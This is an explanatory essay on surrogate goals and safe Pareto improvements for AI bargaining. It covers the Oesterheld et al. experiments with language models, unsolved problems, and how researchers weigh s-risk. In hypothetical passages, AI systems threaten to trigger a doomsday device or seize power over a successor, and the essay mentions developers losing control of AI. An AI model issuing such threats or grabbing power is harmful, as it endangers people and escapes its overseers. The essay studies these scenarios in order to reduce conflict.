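A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives to an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* later compared the surrogate goal to a "honeypot", a decoy that attracts attackers.

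Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him, and he tells it to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad as the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. She is as likely as before to get what she wants, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

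The same change would help in the dispute between A and B. If both sides threatened to burn money worth 10 instead of creating suffering, two firm negotiators who clashed would each lose 10 rather than 50, and no digital minds would suffer.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Neither side has to become less demanding, and the parties do not have to agree on what a fair deal would be, which is often the hardest part of a negotiation.

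A safe Pareto improvement can also make a conflict less destructive without preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes one AI system that demands 50% of the control over a successor and another that demands 80%. If they fail to agree, the second will trigger a doomsday device. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, both will try to seize power without using such a device. A struggle for power would still be terrible, but both would prefer it to the device being triggered.

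### The first experiments

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A successful model would give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, and would otherwise behave as before.

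The simplest method, explaining the idea in the instructions, worked poorly. Training a model on suitable examples worked best, followed closely by a three-step method. In that method, a model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money and, if so, rewrote the threat as an ordinary one. It then responded to the rewritten version in a separate conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. This matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in. The researchers also tried training a model specifically for the rewriting step.

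The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, the models could save money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed their behaviour by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. Side effects matter because Bob would not want his agent to waste resources on saving other people's banknotes.

These results show that the basic behaviour is technically possible, even in models as old as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But the models could only give in or refuse, and every money-burning threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. Real conflicts are more complicated. For example, a threat against one country may draw in a third, while burning money would not. The experiments also did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat.

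### What surrogate goals leave unsolved

Credibility is a serious problem between rival states. A government would have to convince its enemy that its AI system really cared about something meaningless, possibly by letting the enemy inspect the system. If the enemy suspected a trick, it would threaten the original target instead.

Even an enemy that believed in the surrogate goal would have no reason to threaten it instead of the original goal if both threats worked equally well. To encourage the enemy to target the surrogate goal, the defender could make its system slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if the enemy ignored the surrogate goal anyway, perhaps through incompetence, the defender would be more likely to suffer the harm it was trying to avoid.

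Private information makes surrogate goals harder to implement (Baumann, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*). *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener that alone knows how much each threat would damage its reputation. Most governments would probably suffer more political damage from torturing digital minds than from burning money, so they would prefer the harmless threat to burn money. A regime whose supporters enjoyed cruelty might prefer to threaten torture. To get that regime to switch to the harmless threat, the defender would have to give in to harmless threats more readily, which would reward every other threatener too.

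Making conflict less dangerous might also encourage both sides to demand more. A safe Pareto improvement works only if both sides bargain as though the original costs still applied. If A and B instead considered the lower cost, each would be firm whenever it thought the chance of the other being firm was below about 17%, rather than 10%. If each were firm that often, both would be firm in 2.8% of disputes instead of 1%. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to accept such a scheme only if joining it does not encourage the other side to demand more, but has not settled how to define that condition.

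Surrogate goals may also have to come before any other commitments. The agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This is normally a sensible safety rule, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception for that case, but any exception to a rule against changing values might create a new danger.

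Finally, surrogate goals offer little protection from a leader who wants to cause suffering for its own sake. They are most useful against threats that both sides would rather not see carried out.

### Whether one dominant power would be safer

A single power that controlled the world would have no rival to threaten or race against, but also nobody to stop it from being cruel.

Suppose each government independently has a 10% chance of treating digital minds terribly. If one government rules everything, there is a 10% chance that all digital minds suffer. If ten governments each control a tenth of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one government is cruel. In both cases, a tenth of digital minds suffer on average. Whether a divided world is better therefore depends on the other effects of dividing power. Competition and threats could increase suffering, while pressure from humane governments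 could reduce it.

Avoiding a single bad ruler would not be enough to prevent an s-risk. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics who permanently controlled just 1% of the reachable universe could still cause astronomical suffering. The essay adds that trying to remove them whatever the consequences would risk war.

### Strong defence and compassion

Weapons that favour the defender make a first strike less attractive, and many people who study war would welcome them. Baumann worries that they could increase s-risks even more than strong offensive weapons would, because a government that nobody can attack can abuse everyone within its borders. North Korea's nuclear weapons already help protect it from foreign intervention. In a civilisation spread across galaxies, distance alone might make every territory impossible to invade.

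The alternative is dangerous, since the weapons needed to rescue victims could also start a great power war. The two concerns would conflict more if humanity settled space than they will in the near future, when such a war could do immense damage and nobody can yet create astronomical suffering.

Greater compassion has mixed effects too. It would probably reduce incidental suffering, because voters who cared about digital minds would demand better treatment for them. But a threat to make digital minds suffer works only against a government that cares about them. If B's concern for the victims doubled the harm it felt from A's threat, from 40 to 80, B would choose to be firm only if it thought A had less than about a 7% chance of being firm too. A would then have more reason to make the threat. This is a reason to prepare for such threats as moral concern for digital minds grows, though it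 does not make indifference desirable.

### How researchers weigh the risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that deliberately caused suffering is among the largest sources of s-risk, and that making AI systems more cooperative is one of the best ways to reduce it. In its recent agenda, the Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but thinks there is enough chance of a mistake to justify the research. For example, a system or its developers might make an early commitment that prevents them from using these improvements later.

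A common objection is that smarter AI systems will be better at solving these problems than people are today. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that developers might lose control of AI before they have any trustworthy systems to ask, and that early systems might lock in poor ways of bargaining. Its recent agenda adds that, in informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. That weakens the case for leaving the work to AI now, but it is weak evidence about far more capable systems.

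Other researchers are less certain that s-risks deserve special attention. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates war as the greatest threat from AI misuse, with high severity and moderate plausibility. He gives only question marks for a category that includes suffering in conscious AI, partly because its importance depends on disputed philosophical assumptions. He also says that his scores come from intuition, not rigorous analysis. *Risks from malevolent actors* recommends work on cruel leaders only "sometimes", because its publisher, 80,000 Hours, knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

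Nobody has a reliable probability for any of these routes. Suppose an s-risk requires four things: digital minds that can suffer, the technology to create them in vast numbers, a conflict that gives someone a reason to mistreat them, and nobody able to stop it. If each has a 10% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1% chance, it is 1 in 100 million. Weighted by probability, an outcome 125,000 times as bad as a decade of worldwide agony would be equivalent to about 12 such decades on the first estimate, but only about four and a half days of that agony on the second. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and there is no good evidence for choosing between them.

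Moral views add to the disagreement. Althaus says in *David Althaus's Shortform* that his concerns about fanatics matter much more to people focused on preventing s-risks than to those focused on achieving a very good future. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise accepts that its work is more clearly important to people who give special weight to suffering. But it argues that others also have good reason to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, since it could cause extinction or waste much of what humanity might have achieved.
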